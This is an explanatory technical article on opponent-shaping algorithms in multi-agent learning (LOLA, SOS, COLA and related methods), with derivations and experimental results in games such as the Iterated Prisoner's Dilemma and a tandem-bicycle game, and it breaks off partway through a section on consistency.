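# Opponent shaping after LOLA: SOS, COLA, POLA and meta-value learning

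## How LOLA works and why it needed repair

Opponent shaping is a family of methods in multi-agent machine learning in which an agent chooses its own learning steps partly for their effect on how another agent learns. The first of these methods was Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA). In the paper of that name, Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) had pairs of LOLA agents play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The agents mostly learned to cooperate, whereas agents that simply followed their own gradients learned to defect. SOS (stable opponent shaping), COLA (consistent LOLA), POLA (proximal LOLA) and meta-value learning keep LOLA's idea but change its learning rule, each to fix a different fault.

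### Differentiable games and what to aim for in them

All of these methods work in differentiable games. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (Letcher, Foerster and colleagues, 2018) defines these as games in which each player $i$ controls a vector of real parameters $\theta^i$ and tries to minimize a loss $L^i$, which is a twice continuously differentiable function of all players' parameters. The parameters can be the weights of a neural network or a few numbers that set how often a player cooperates. Everything that follows needs only two players.

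Write $\nabla_i$ for the derivative with respect to $\theta^i$. Each player can compute the gradient of its own loss in its own parameters, and stacking these gives the simultaneous gradient

$$\xi = (\nabla_1 L^1,\ \nabla_2 L^2).$$

A naive learner does gradient descent using its own component of $\xi$, treating the other player's parameters as fixed. If both players do this with step size $\alpha$, the joint update is $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \alpha\xi$.

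With one player this is ordinary gradient descent, which finds local minima under mild conditions. With two players it can fail even in a very small game. Suppose player 1 controls $x$ and player 2 controls $y$, with losses $L^1 = xy$ and $L^2 = -xy$. Then $\xi = (y, -x)$, and one step takes $(x, y)$ to $(x - \alpha y,\ y + \alpha x)$. Each step multiplies the squared distance from the origin by $1 + \alpha^2$, so for any positive $\alpha$ the players spiral away from the origin, which is the game's only equilibrium.

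"Equilibrium" here means Nash equilibrium, a point where no player can lower its loss by changing only its own parameters. (The local version considers only small changes.) Letcher and colleagues argue that this standard target in game theory is the wrong one for gradient learners. In their example, both players' losses equal $xy$. The origin is a Nash equilibrium because player 1's loss is zero for any $x$ when $y = 0$, and player 2's is zero for any $y$ when $x = 0$. But if the players move together to $(t, -t)$, both losses fall to $-t^2$, which decreases without limit as $t$ grows, so the origin is a poor place for a learning algorithm to settle.

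What tells the two games apart is the game's Hessian, the matrix of derivatives of $\xi$:

$$H = \begin{pmatrix} \nabla_{11} L^1 & \nabla_{12} L^1 \\ \nabla_{21} L^2 & \nabla_{22} L^2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The rows of $H$ come from different losses, so $H$ is generally not symmetric. A stable fixed point is one where $\xi = 0$ and $H$ is positive semi-definite, meaning that $v^\top H v \ge 0$ for every direction $v$. When both losses are $xy$, the direction $v = (1, -1)$ gives $-2$, so the origin is not a stable fixed point. When the losses are $xy$ and $-xy$, $v^\top H v$ is zero in every direction, so the origin is a stable fixed point and a sensible target, although naive learning does not reach it.

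Stable fixed points are a game's closest equivalent to the local minima of a single loss, but they need not be Nash equilibria. If $L^1 = xy - x^4$ and $L^2 = -xy$, the origin is a stable fixed point even though player 1 could lower its loss by moving $x$ away from 0 in either direction. The convergence proofs of Letcher and colleagues also require $H$ to be invertible, for the same reason that the second-derivative test in calculus is inconclusive when the second derivative is zero.

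### Deriving the update

A LOLA agent drops the assumption that the other player stands still. Agent 1 minimises its loss as it will be after agent 2's next step, which it predicts to be a naive one:

$$L^1(\theta^1,\ \theta^2 + \Delta\theta^2), \qquad \Delta\theta^2 = -\alpha \nabla_2 L^2(\theta^1, \theta^2).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the look-ahead rate, the step size that agent 1 assumes agent 2 will use. Agent 2's true step size may differ, but in the examples below both agents also learn at rate $\alpha$. Importantly, $\Delta\theta^2$ depends on $\theta^1$, because the slope agent 2 follows depends on what agent 1 is doing.

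If the step is small, a first-order Taylor expansion turns the objective into $L^1 + (\nabla_2 L^1)^\top \Delta\theta^2$. Differentiating that with respect to $\theta^1$, with the product rule on the second part, gives

$$\nabla_1 L^1 \;+\; (\nabla_{21} L^1)^\top \Delta\theta^2 \;+\; (\nabla_1 \Delta\theta^2)^\top \nabla_2 L^1,$$

and agent 1 moves by $-\alpha$ times the sum.

A naive learner uses only the plain gradient $\nabla_1 L^1$. The middle term is the LookAhead correction, which adjusts agent 1's gradient for agent 2's next step but treats that step as fixed.

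The last term is the shaping term. Its factor $\nabla_1 \Delta\theta^2$ measures how agent 2's next step would change with agent 1's parameters, and $\nabla_2 L^1$ measures how agent 1's loss changes with agent 2's parameters. Their product moves agent 1 towards parameters that steer agent 2's learning in agent 1's favour. The term equals $-\alpha(\nabla_{21} L^2)^\top \nabla_2 L^1$, so agent 1 needs second derivatives of the opponent's loss to compute it.

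Without the shaping term, the rule is LookAhead. Letcher and colleagues named it, but it predates LOLA. Zhang and Lesser proved in *Multi-Agent Learning with Policy Prediction* (2010) that it reaches Nash equilibria in a restricted class of games.

In the spiralling game, player 2's predicted step is $\alpha x$, and player 1's three terms are $y$, $\alpha x$ and $\alpha x$. Each correction pulls $x$ towards zero, and by symmetry the same happens to $y$. With $\alpha = 0.1$, each step multiplies the squared distance from the origin by 1.01 under naive learning, about 0.990 under LookAhead and about 0.970 under LOLA. So in this game naive learning diverges, prediction alone is enough to make it converge, and shaping speeds up the convergence.

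"LOLA" can mean slightly different rules in different papers. Foerster and colleagues left out the middle term, on the grounds that shaping was what interested them, and Letcher and colleagues put it back. There is also a version without the Taylor expansion. Willi, Letcher and colleagues (2022), in *COLA*, use "exact LOLA" for the rule that differentiates $L^1(\theta^1, \theta^2 + \Delta\theta^2)$ directly, which amounts to

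$$\nabla_1 L^1(\theta^1, \theta^2 + \Delta\theta^2) + (\nabla_1 \Delta\theta^2)^\top\, \nabla_2 L^1(\theta^1, \theta^2 + \Delta\theta^2).$$

Exact LOLA takes both slopes at the predicted position instead of using a linear approximation. If $L^1$ is linear in $\theta^2$, as in the $xy$ games, the two versions are identical. Willi and colleagues saw them behave differently in only one game, Chicken, where Taylor LOLA crashed and exact LOLA swerved at high look-ahead rates. The agents that Foerster and colleagues label "LOLA-Ex" follow the Taylor rule. They are called "exact" because they compute its derivatives exactly instead of estimating them from sampled play.

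### Tit-for-tat in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma

The main test of LOLA was the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma (IPD). In each round both agents either cooperate (C) or defect (D), with these losses for agent 1 and agent 2:

| | Agent 2: C | Agent 2: D |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1: C** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| **Agent 1: D** | 0, 3 | 2, 2 |

Cooperating adds 1 to an agent's own loss and takes 2 off the other agent's, so in a single round an agent always does better by defecting. The IPD repeats the round forever and discounts each successive round by a factor $\gamma = 0.96$. Multiplying the total discounted loss by $1 - \gamma$ puts it back on the scale of one round, so permanent mutual cooperation has a loss of 1 and permanent mutual defection a loss of 2.

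The agents remember one round. A policy is therefore five probabilities of cooperating: one for the opening move and one after each of the outcomes CC, CD, DC and DD, with agent 1's move written first. The two opening probabilities give a distribution $p_0$ over first-round outcomes, and the other eight give a matrix $M$ of transition probabilities from one outcome to the next. Agent 1's loss then has a closed form,

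$$L^1 = (1-\gamma)\, p_0^\top (I - \gamma M)^{-1} \ell^1, \qquad \ell^1 = (1, 3, 0, 2)^\top,$$

which is smooth in all ten probabilities. That makes the IPD a differentiable game in which both agents can compute every derivative exactly.

Tit-for-tat cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. For agent 1 the five probabilities are 1, 1, 0, 1, 0. Two tit-for-tat players form a Nash equilibrium with loss 1, and two unconditional defectors form another with loss 2. There are infinitely many other equilibria, and learning rules can differ in which one they find.

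Naive learners tend to end up at mutual defection because cooperation is worthwhile only against an opponent that reciprocates strongly enough. Suppose agent 1 reacts only to agent 2's last move, and is more likely by $r$ to cooperate after cooperation than after defection. When agent 2 cooperates, it loses 1 now and can expect to gain $2r$ one round later, which is worth $2\gamma r$ today. Cooperation is therefore worthwhile only if $r > 1/(2\gamma)$, or about 0.52. Tit-for-tat has $r = 1$, but random policies with cooperation probabilities around one half have $r$ near zero on average, so both agents' gradients point towards defection. Cooijmans, Aghajohari and Courville (2023), in *Meta-Value Learning*, note that naive learning finds tit-for-tat only if it starts close enough to it. The problem also occurs beyond five-parameter policies. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent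 Shaping in LLM Agents*, trained two agents built on a small language model as naive learners in a finite version of the game, and the agents also converged to mutual defection.

Agent 2's gain from cooperating, $2\gamma r - 1$, rises with $r$, and agent 1 benefits whenever agent 2 cooperates. The shaping term therefore pushes a LOLA agent to raise $r$, making its own cooperation conditional, even while agent 2 still does better by defecting.

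Foerster and colleagues ran 50 training runs and reported average returns per round, which are the losses with the sign reversed. With exact derivatives, two LOLA agents reached −1.06 and two naive learners −1.98. With derivatives estimated from sampled games, they reached −1.17 and −1.98. Nobody had written reciprocity into the rule, and *AI Finds A Way* (2026) reports that the result surprised the researchers. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) reran the exact version in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* and got similar returns of −1.04 and −1.98.

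The original paper also reports that, with exact derivatives, 81.0% of LOLA agents played tit-for-tat, compared with 20.8% of naive learners. With sampled derivatives, the shares were 66.4% and 20.0%. The naive percentages look too high. No pair can average below −2, so if a fifth of the naive pairs had been cooperating through tit-for-tat, the average return for naive learners would have been about −1.8 or better. Their reported returns are lower, so some of the agents counted as playing tit-for-tat must in practice have been defecting. The returns are therefore more reliable than the percentages.

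In a separate comparison, two naive learners earned −1.99 each and two LOLA agents earned −1.04 each. When a LOLA agent played a naive learner, the LOLA agent earned −1.28 and the naive learner earned −1.54. An agent therefore did better by switching from naive learning to LOLA, whichever of the two its opponent used. A second-order agent, which predicts that its opponent will take a LOLA step instead of a naive one, earned −1.17 against LOLA, worse than the −1.04 that LOLA earned against itself. Foerster and colleagues took this as a sign that two LOLA agents might be in equilibrium among gradient-based rules, though they tried only one higher order and did not prove it.

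The shaping term does seem to be responsible for LOLA's cooperation. When Letcher and colleagues ran the same game with $\alpha = 1$, LOLA mostly found tit-for-tat, while LookAhead, which lacks only that term, mostly defected. The look-ahead rate also matters, because both of LOLA's corrections are multiplied by $\alpha$, so a LOLA agent with a tiny rate is close to a naive learner. Willi and colleagues found that all the algorithms they compared ended in mutual defection at a rate of 0.03.

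Foerster and colleagues then tested LOLA on the Coin Game, in which a red and a blue agent collect coins on a grid. An agent earns one point for any coin it takes, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses two points. The policies were recurrent neural networks. Naive learners took coins indiscriminately, while about 80% of the coins that LOLA agents picked up were their own colour. That share fell to about 60% when each agent had to infer the other's policy from its moves. In *Learning to model other minds*, OpenAI's post on the method, Foerster, Chen and colleagues acknowledged instability in that setting and said that LOLA needed a lot of memory and computation.

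### What later authors found wrong

Letcher and colleagues showed that the shaping term can be nonzero at a stable fixed point, so LOLA can push agents away from a good solution. In their "tandem" game, about two cyclists facing opposite ways, LOLA leaves both worse off. Willi and colleagues objected that each LOLA agent assumes the other is a naive learner, which is false when two LOLA agents play each other. Cooijmans and colleagues added that a LOLA agent looks only one step ahead and assumes its own policy stays fixed while it predicts the opponent's step. Zhao, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness*, attributed LOLA's frequent failures with neural networks partly to its update depending on how a policy is encoded, so that two agents with identical behaviour can behave differently after the same update.

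In *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022) make a fifth complaint, that this kind of shaping needs higher-order derivatives and white-box access to the opponent's learning algorithm. Garcia Segura and colleagues point out that SOS and COLA still have that problem.

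## SOS: shaping an opponent without leaving the game's equilibria

Letcher and colleagues start from the minimum requirement that a learning rule should leave players at a stable fixed point if they are already there. Naive learning meets this requirement because both players' gradients are zero at such a point. LookAhead also meets it because its correction is proportional to the opponent's gradient. LOLA does not meet it because agent 1's shaping term depends on $\nabla_2L^1$, the effect of agent 2's parameters on agent 1's loss. That effect can be large even when neither agent can improve its own loss by changing its own parameters.

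### The tandem game

To show the harm this can do, Letcher and colleagues imagine two agents on a tandem bicycle, facing opposite ways. They pedal with forces $x$ and $y$, and a negative force means pedalling backwards. Their losses are

$$L^1 = (x+y)^2 - 2x, \qquad L^2 = (x+y)^2 - 2y.$$

The squared term penalises the agents for working against each other, and the linear terms reflect that pedalling forwards is easier. With $s = x + y$, the gradient of each agent's loss with respect to its own parameter is $2(s-1)$, so the stable fixed points are the points where $s = 1$. The two losses there are $1-2x$ and $2x-1$, which average 0.

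Agent 1's three LOLA terms are

$$2(s-1) \;-\; 4\alpha(s-1) \;-\; 4\alpha s,$$

and agent 2's are the same. At $s=1$ the first two vanish but the shaping term is $-4\alpha$, so both agents pedal harder and leave the equilibrium. The three terms cancel only at

$$s = \frac{1-2\alpha}{1-4\alpha},$$

which is $4/3$ when $\alpha = 0.1$. The agents always make identical moves, so $x-y$ never changes. From any given start, each agent therefore ends up with a loss exactly $4/9$ higher than at the equilibrium on the same path.

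Letcher and colleagues call this behaviour "arrogant". Each agent pedals harder because it predicts that the other will respond by easing off, as a naive learner would. Both agents do this, so neither eases off.

The paper states that LOLA can only converge to worse losses "for any $\alpha$", on the grounds that the resting value of $s$ is always above 1. That inequality holds only for $\alpha < 1/4$, although LOLA does badly in this game at every rate. One LOLA step multiplies the distance from the resting value by $1 - 4\alpha(1-4\alpha)$, which lies between $3/4$ and 1 when $\alpha$ is below $1/4$. At exactly $1/4$ there is no resting point, and both agents keep speeding up. Above $1/4$ the multiplier exceeds 1, so LOLA moves away from its resting point and the losses grow without limit. With $\alpha = 1$, for example, the resting value is $1/3$, where the average loss would be $-2/9$,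 better than at any equilibrium, but LOLA stays there only if it starts there.

### The SOS update

SOS multiplies the shaping term by a number $p$ between 0 and 1, which it recomputes at every step. Let $\xi_0$ be the LookAhead gradient for both agents, and let $\chi$ collect the shaping terms without their factor of $-\alpha$, so that agent 1's part is $(\nabla_{21}L^2)^\top\nabla_2L^1$. The update is

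$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \alpha\,(\xi_0 - p\,\alpha\chi).$$

This is LookAhead when $p=0$ and LOLA when $p=1$. A constant $p$ between the two would not solve the problem. In the tandem game with $\alpha = 0.1$, holding $p$ at 0.5 would move the resting point only from $4/3$ to $8/7$.

SOS instead computes two upper limits on $p$ and uses the smaller. The first keeps the update pointing broadly the same way as LookAhead. If the shaping part $-\alpha\chi$ already has a non-negative inner product with $\xi_0$, then $p_1 = 1$. Otherwise $p_1$ is the ratio

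$$\frac{a\,\xi_0^\top\xi_0}{\alpha\,\chi^\top\xi_0},$$

capped at 1, where $a$ is a constant between 0 and 1. This ensures that shaping never cancels more than a fraction $a$ of the LookAhead step, so the agents cannot come to rest at a point where LookAhead would still move.

The first limit does nothing at an equilibrium, where $\xi_0 = 0$ and $p_1 = 1$. The second limit handles that case by switching shaping off as the players' gradients vanish. For another constant $b$ between 0 and 1,

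$$p_2 = \|\xi\|^2 \ \text{ if } \|\xi\| < b, \qquad p_2 = 1 \ \text{ otherwise}.$$

Suppose two SOS agents start at LOLA's resting point in the tandem game, with $\alpha = 0.1$ and $a = b = 0.5$. Each agent's own gradient is $2/3$, so $\|\xi\| \approx 0.94$ and $p_2 = 1$. The components of $\xi_0$ and $\alpha\chi$ are all $8/15$, so the two terms cancel and LOLA's update is zero. In SOS, $p_1 = a = 0.5$, so the update keeps half of the LookAhead gradient. Each agent reduces its force by $0.1 \times 4/15 \approx 0.027$, and $s$ falls from 1.333 to 1.28. The distance to $s=1$ shrinks by 16% a step at first. After four steps $\|\xi\|$ is below 0.5 and $p_2$ determines $p$. As $p$ falls to zero, the rate approaches LookAhead's 32%.

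### What the theorems guarantee

Letcher and colleagues prove that, for small enough $\alpha$, both LookAhead and SOS converge to a stable fixed point if they start close enough to it. They also prove that a random start near a strict saddle (a fixed point where $H$ has an eigenvalue with negative real part) has zero probability of leading to that saddle. If SOS converges, it converges to a fixed point of the game.

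In the proof, each LookAhead step multiplies a small displacement from a fixed point by $I - \alpha G$, where $G = (I - \alpha H_o)H$ and $H_o$ is $H$ with its diagonal blocks set to zero. If every eigenvalue of $G$ has positive real part and $\alpha$ is small enough, repeated steps shrink the displacement to zero.

The spiralling game shows why LookAhead's correction is needed. There $H$ has eigenvalues $\pm i$, which is pure rotation. The correction adds $\alpha$ to each eigenvalue, and that small inward pull is enough. Something similar happens in general. In directions $v$ where $v^\top H v > 0$, $H$ itself already pulls inwards. Where $v^\top H v = 0$, $H$ only rotates, and LookAhead adds an inward pull of $\alpha\|Hv\|^2$. This is positive because an invertible $H$ cannot send $v$ to zero. (The full proof also needs a change of coordinates, since $G$ need not be positive definite.)

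The result carries over to SOS because $p = \|\xi\|^2$ near a fixed point. Both $p$ and its derivative are zero at that point, so SOS matches LookAhead to first order. At a strict saddle, the same matrix stretches displacements in at least one direction, so SOS moves away from the saddle for almost every starting point.

These guarantees do not strictly cover the tandem game, because its equilibria form a line and its Hessian is singular. The proof also gives no figure for how small $\alpha$ must be. In the tandem game the LookAhead gradient is $2(1-2\alpha)(s-1)$, which has the wrong sign once $\alpha$ exceeds $1/2$, and Willi and colleagues saw SOS diverge there at high look-ahead rates. Requiring a small $\alpha$ is a drawback for a shaping method, because it also makes the shaping weak.

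Nor can anyone remove the word "local". Letcher (2020), in *On the Impossibility of Global Convergence in Multi-Loss Optimization*, constructed a two-player game whose only fixed point is a strict maximum, where both players can lower their losses by moving in any direction. A reasonable algorithm should not settle there, and it has nowhere else to settle. In a second game, with

$$L^1 = xy - \tfrac{x^2}{2} + \tfrac{y^2}{2} + \tfrac{x^4}{4} - \tfrac{y^4}{4} = -L^2,$$

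Letcher proved that when $\alpha$ is small, SOS, LOLA and several other methods almost surely stay bounded but never converge. Adding a good equilibrium may not help, because the region from which an algorithm reaches it can be arbitrarily small.

A newer impossibility result does not apply to SOS. *Homological Barriers to Stable Learning of First-Order Nash Equilibria* (Soleymani, Farina and colleagues, 2026) proves that, in games whose set of equilibria contains a loop, no continuous, deterministic learning rule can both leave every equilibrium in place and draw all starting points stably towards the whole set. The SOS update is discontinuous because, with $b = 0.5$, $p_2$ jumps from 0.25 to 1 as $\|\xi\|$ crosses 0.5. The theorem also assumes a bounded strategy space without holes, whereas SOS normally works with unbounded parameters.

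### Experiments

In the tandem game, Letcher and colleagues ran SOS and LOLA 300 times each from random starting points around the origin, with $\alpha = 0.1$ and $a = b = 0.5$. The average loss was 0 for SOS and 4/9 for LOLA, as the algebra predicts. SOS also escaped LOLA's resting points when they started it there.

The IPD experiment tested whether SOS had given up too much shaping. With $\alpha = 1$, SOS mostly learned tit-for-tat, and its losses were almost identical to LOLA's. Consensus Optimisation and Symplectic Gradient Adjustment, two methods built for stable convergence, mostly defected, like LookAhead. The theorems explain little of SOS's success because they require a small $\alpha$ and concern fixed points at finite parameter values. If the parameters are log-odds of cooperating, as in the experiments of Willi and colleagues, tit-for-tat and unconditional defection both require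 infinite parameter values.

The third experiment used a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator network produces samples and a discriminator network tries to tell them from real data. The data came from a mixture of many Gaussian clusters. Generators often fail on such data by covering only a few clusters or by hopping between them, and naive learning failed in both ways. SOS, LOLA and the two stable methods covered all the clusters, as did LookAhead, but very slowly. After 6,000 to 8,000 iterations, SOS and Consensus Optimisation were slightly closer to the true distribution than the others, though Letcher and colleagues say that sampling noise might explain the difference from LOLA. They also report, without plotting it, that LOLA often drifted away from the correct distribution after 8,000 to 10,000 iterations, whereas SOS stayed. This suggests that LOLA's failure to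 stay at an equilibrium also matters for neural networks.

### Is leaving an equilibrium always a fault?

A rule can preserve every stable fixed point and still reach a bad one, as LookAhead does in the IPD. Even the tandem game's equilibria are not the best joint outcome, since the average loss, $s^2 - s$, reaches its minimum of $-1/4$ at $s = 1/2$. SOS's second limit depends only on the size of the gradient, so it switches off shaping near good and bad equilibria alike. Letcher and colleagues therefore set $b$ to only 0.1 in the IPD to avoid settling at poor stable fixed points.

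Shcherbinin, Redina and colleagues (2026), in *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry*, treat the nonzero shaping term as useful for this reason. They studied Stag Hunt, a game with two stable equilibria, one where both players cooperate and a worse one where neither does. They used Meta-MAPG, which Kim and colleagues developed in 2021 to help agents adapt quickly. It adds two corrections to naive learning. One accounts for the agent's own future learning. The other accounts for the other agent's future learning and is a multi-step relative of LOLA's shaping term.

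From a 21 × 21 grid of starting policies, naive learning reached cooperation in 27.0% of cases and Meta-MAPG in 42.6%. At 72 grid points the usual outcome changed from failure to cooperation, and at none did it change the other way. Larger steps were not the cause, since naive learning stayed at 27.2% when Shcherbinin and colleagues matched the size of its early updates to Meta-MAPG's. They also tried each correction on its own, with 100 random seeds per method:

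| Method | Cooperation in Stag Hunt | Cooperation in the IPD |
|---|---|---|
| Naive learning | 27% | 8% |
| Own-learning correction only | 27% | 8% |
| Shaping correction only | 42% | 32% |
| Both corrections | 42% | 37% |

So the shaping correction accounts for essentially all of the gain. But Shcherbinin and colleagues accept the other objection to LOLA, that shaping moves the resting point away from the original equilibrium. The shift is roughly proportional to the correction's strength, $\lambda$. Their remedy is to "shape then cool", where the agents learn with shaping for a while, then switch it off or fade it out quickly enough that its total remaining effect is finite. If the agents are in the good equilibrium's region of attraction when the cooling starts, and they stay in it, they converge to the original equilibrium with probability one.

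Over 80 seeds in Stag Hunt, naive learning reached cooperation in 31.25% of runs, constant shaping in 41.25% and shape-then-cool in 42.50%. The last two differ by a single run, so the experiment gives no evidence that cooling was necessary. This is probably because the shaping correction in Stag Hunt mostly points towards the cooperative corner and can't push the agents any further once they reach it. In the tandem game, by contrast, the correction pushes them past the equilibrium.

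SOS also reduces shaping as the agents settle, but it does so automatically, whereas shape-then-cool needs a fixed switching time or a signal such as the rate of cooperation. Such a signal can at least distinguish a good equilibrium from a bad one, which SOS cannot do from the size of the gradient. It is unknown whether either approach can reliably choose equilibria for neural networks. In Shcherbinin and colleagues' tests on Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, shaping alone had the highest mean return, but one seed produced most of the gain and the median was zero for every method. With a fixed switching time, none of 25 runs learned the task.

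### Arrogance and welfare equilibria

Levi, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Danger Of Arrogance*, explain LOLA's failure in the tandem game differently. They describe LOLA as an approximation to a Stackelberg strategy, the best choice for a player who moves first and can count on the other to respond in its own best interest. LOLA replaces that best response with a single gradient step. The strategy makes sense for one leader and one follower, but two LOLA agents both try to lead.

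In the tandem game, a follower's best response to $x$ is $y = 1-x$. This leaves the leader with a loss of $1-2x$, so the leader should pedal as hard as it can. Levi and colleagues limited both forces to between −2 and 3 and reported rewards instead of losses. If both players try to lead, each chooses 3 and gets a reward of −30.

Their alternative is a welfare equilibrium. Each agent still assumes that the other will respond selfishly, but it maximises some measure of joint welfare instead of its own reward. If both maximise the lower of the two rewards, they choose $x = y = 1/2$, which is a stable fixed point, and get 0 each. Adopting a welfare objective can also raise an agent's own reward. Against a selfish leader, the agent gets −11.24 instead of the −30 it would get if it were selfish too, and against an agent with the welfare objective, it gets 0 instead of −6.24.

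No single measure of welfare works in every game, so Levi and colleagues let agents learn which one to use. Over many training episodes, each agent tries several objectives and comes to favour those that earn it the most reward. They tested this in Chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and get −100 each if neither swerves. Exact LOLA agents with a look-ahead rate of 25 crashed, whereas Willi and colleagues saw exact LOLA agents swerve with a much lower look-ahead rate of 0.5. Agents that could choose their objective learned to avoid the crash, and against a naive learner they went back to being selfish and did as well as LOLA. The method needs a ready-made list of objectives and many fresh starts against the same opponent.

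However, trying to lead is not always a mistake. In Letcher's game whose only fixed point is a strict maximum, two Stackelberg players choose that point and each get a reward of 0, while algorithms that cycle give each player less than −1. An outcome that looks unacceptable from the gradients alone can therefore be better than the alternatives.

Levi and colleagues left SOS out of their analysis because it already addresses arrogance, but it does so only partly. Willi and colleagues found that SOS agents playing Chicken crash at high look-ahead rates, just as Taylor LOLA agents do. SOS limits how strongly an agent acts on its prediction of the opponent, but the agent still models the opponent as a naive learner.

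## COLA and meta-value learning: agents that predict each other correctly

When two LOLA agents or two SOS agents learn together, each wrongly assumes that the other is a naive learner. Willi and colleagues built COLA to remove this error, and they also tested whether it causes LOLA's arrogant behavior.

### Higher-order LOLA

An obvious repair is to predict a LOLA step instead of a naive one. Foerster and colleagues had already proposed this as higher-order LOLA. Write $h_1^n$ and $h_2^n$ for the steps of two agents of order $n$. Order 0 is naive learning, and each order follows from the one below:

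$$h_1^{n+1} = -\alpha \nabla_1\big[L^1(\theta^1,\ \theta^2 + h_2^n)\big], \qquad h_2^{n+1} = -\alpha \nabla_2\big[L^2(\theta^1 + h_1^n,\ \theta^2)\big].$$

Order 1 is exact LOLA. An order-2 agent predicts a LOLA agent correctly but mispredicts another order-2 agent, and at every higher order, agents likewise mispredict others of their own order. In the IPD experiment of Foerster and colleagues, when an order-2 agent played a LOLA agent, both did worse than two LOLA agents playing each other.

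If the steps converge as $n$ grows, the gap closes, because orders $n$ and $n+1$ become the same rule. Willi and colleagues proved that the limit is then consistent, provided the derivatives of the steps also converge. But the steps may not converge. In the tandem game with $\alpha = 1$ and $s = x + y$, both agents' steps are $2 - 2s$ at order 0, then $6 - 2s$, $14 - 2s$ and $30 - 2s$ at orders 1, 2 and 3. Each agent expects that if it pedals one unit harder, the other will ease off by two, reducing the total force. So the more total force an agent expects, the harder it pedals, and the predicted push grows with each order.

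The recursion converges in the tandem game only if the rate $\alpha$ is below $3/8$. This calculation agrees with the measurements of Willi and colleagues, in which higher orders came closer to consistency at a rate of 0.3 but not at 0.5. Each extra order also needs another order of derivatives, which soon requires a lot of computation.

### How COLA learns a consistent update

COLA skips the recursion and looks directly for a pair of rules that predict each other. Let $f_1$ and $f_2$ be functions that take both agents' parameters and return each agent's step. They are consistent if, for all parameter values,

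$$f_1 = -\alpha \nabla_1\big[L^1(\theta^1,\ \theta^2 + f_2)\big], \qquad f_2 = -\alpha \nabla_2\big[L^2(\theta^1 + f_1,\ \theta^2)\big].$$

The gradient in the first equation also passes through $f_2$, so agent 1 still shapes agent 2. Unlike in LOLA, $f_2$ is the step agent 2 actually takes.

COLA represents $f_1$ and $f_2$ as two small neural networks. It trains them by sampling random pairs of parameters from a chosen region, measuring the gap between the two sides of each equation and adjusting the networks to shrink it. This requires no derivatives above second order. The trained networks then supply the agents' updates as they learn to play the game. In the tandem game at $\alpha = 1$, the squared error in the equations was 128 for LOLA, 131,072 for sixth-order LOLA and about $3 \times 10^{-14}$ for COLA.

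Economists call a similar requirement consistent conjectural variations. Each player holds a conjecture about how its rivals will respond, and in equilibrium the conjectures are correct. Calderone (2023), in *Consistent Conjectural Variations Equilibrium*, characterises such equilibria for two-player games with approximately quadratic costs. Simple solutions may not exist. *Learning in Conjectural Stackelberg Games* (2025) mentions that two-firm markets with quadratic marginal costs may have no polynomial solutions. Willi and colleagues also leave open whether their equations have solutions in every game.

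### Does misprediction cause arrogance?

Willi and colleagues trace the idea that it does to Letcher (2018), in *Stability and Exploitation in Differentiable Games*. The tandem game is simple enough to check by hand. Take $\alpha = 1$ and suppose that both agents use the same linear update, $f = cs + d$. Agent 1 expects the total force after agent 2's step to be $(1+c)s + d$, and expects each extra unit of its own force to change that total by $1 + c$. The consistency equation becomes

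$$cs + d = 2 - 2(1+c)\big[(1+c)s + d\big].$$

Matching the coefficients of $s$ gives $2c^2 + 5c + 2 = 0$, so $c$ is $-1/2$ or $-2$. The constant terms then give $d = 1$ or $d = -2$. There are therefore two solutions,

$$f = 1 - \tfrac{s}{2} \qquad \text{and} \qquad f = -2s - 2.$$

The first update is zero at $s = 2$ and the second at $s = -1$. The game's equilibria all have $s = 1$, so none of them is a fixed point of either update. The first update takes the agents to $s = 2$ in one step from any starting point. The second triples their distance from $s = -1$ at every step, so they stay there only if they start there.

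At other rates, the resting points of these linear updates satisfy $s^2 - s = 2\alpha$. The left-hand side is also the agents' average loss, which is 0 at an equilibrium. With $\alpha = 0.1$, consistent agents therefore end up with an average loss of 0.2, compared with $4/9$ for LOLA agents, so correct prediction removes about half of the extra loss in this case. Willi and colleagues proved more generally that no linear consistent update, whatever its rate, preserves more than one of the tandem game's equilibria.

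Having two solutions is itself a problem, because agents that train their networks separately could learn different ones and mispredict each other again. This seems less of a problem in practice, at least in small games. Repeated training runs in the tandem game and in Matching Pennies produced nearly the same updates, with average cosine similarities of 0.97 or more.

Competitive gradient descent makes a useful comparison because its agents predict each other correctly without shaping. Schäfer and Anandkumar (2019), in *Competitive Gradient Descent*, have both players jump at each step to the Nash equilibrium of a simplified local game, which includes a penalty on long steps. The two steps satisfy

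$$\Delta\theta^1 = -\alpha\big[\nabla_1 L^1 + (\nabla_{21}L^1)^\top \Delta\theta^2\big], \qquad \Delta\theta^2 = -\alpha\big[\nabla_2 L^2 + (\nabla_{12}L^2)^\top \Delta\theta^1\big].$$

Each agent responds to the step the other actually takes, but treats that step as fixed. Willi and colleagues proved that expanding this rule as a series gives higher-order LookAhead, not higher-order LOLA as Schäfer and Anandkumar had written. If the series had given higher-order LOLA, the rule would have provided a ready-made formula for the consistent update. *ApproxED* (2023) repeats the correction for a version with more players.

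The mistake is understandable because Schäfer and Anandkumar compared the update rules for zero-sum games, where the LookAhead correction and the shaping term are equal. The original LOLA rule had only the shaping term, so it is the same as LookAhead in these games.

In the tandem game, each agent's step under competitive gradient descent is $-2\alpha(s-1)/(1+2\alpha)$. This is zero at $s = 1$, so the method keeps every equilibrium, and it converges at any learning rate. In the IPD, however, its agents defect even at $\alpha = 1$. So agents can predict each other correctly and still keep the equilibria, and shaping is what drives them away. This fits the account of Levi and colleagues, who blame arrogance on both agents trying to lead, because an agent can know exactly what step the other will take and still expect to influence it.

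### What consistency gains

The benefit shows up at high look-ahead rates. In the spiralling game, with $L^1 = xy$ and $L^2 = -xy$, the linear solution to the consistency equations is

$$f_1 = -\frac{\alpha(y + 2\alpha x)}{1 + 2\alpha^2}, \qquad f_2 = -\frac{\alpha(-x + 2\alpha y)}{1 + 2\alpha^2}.$$

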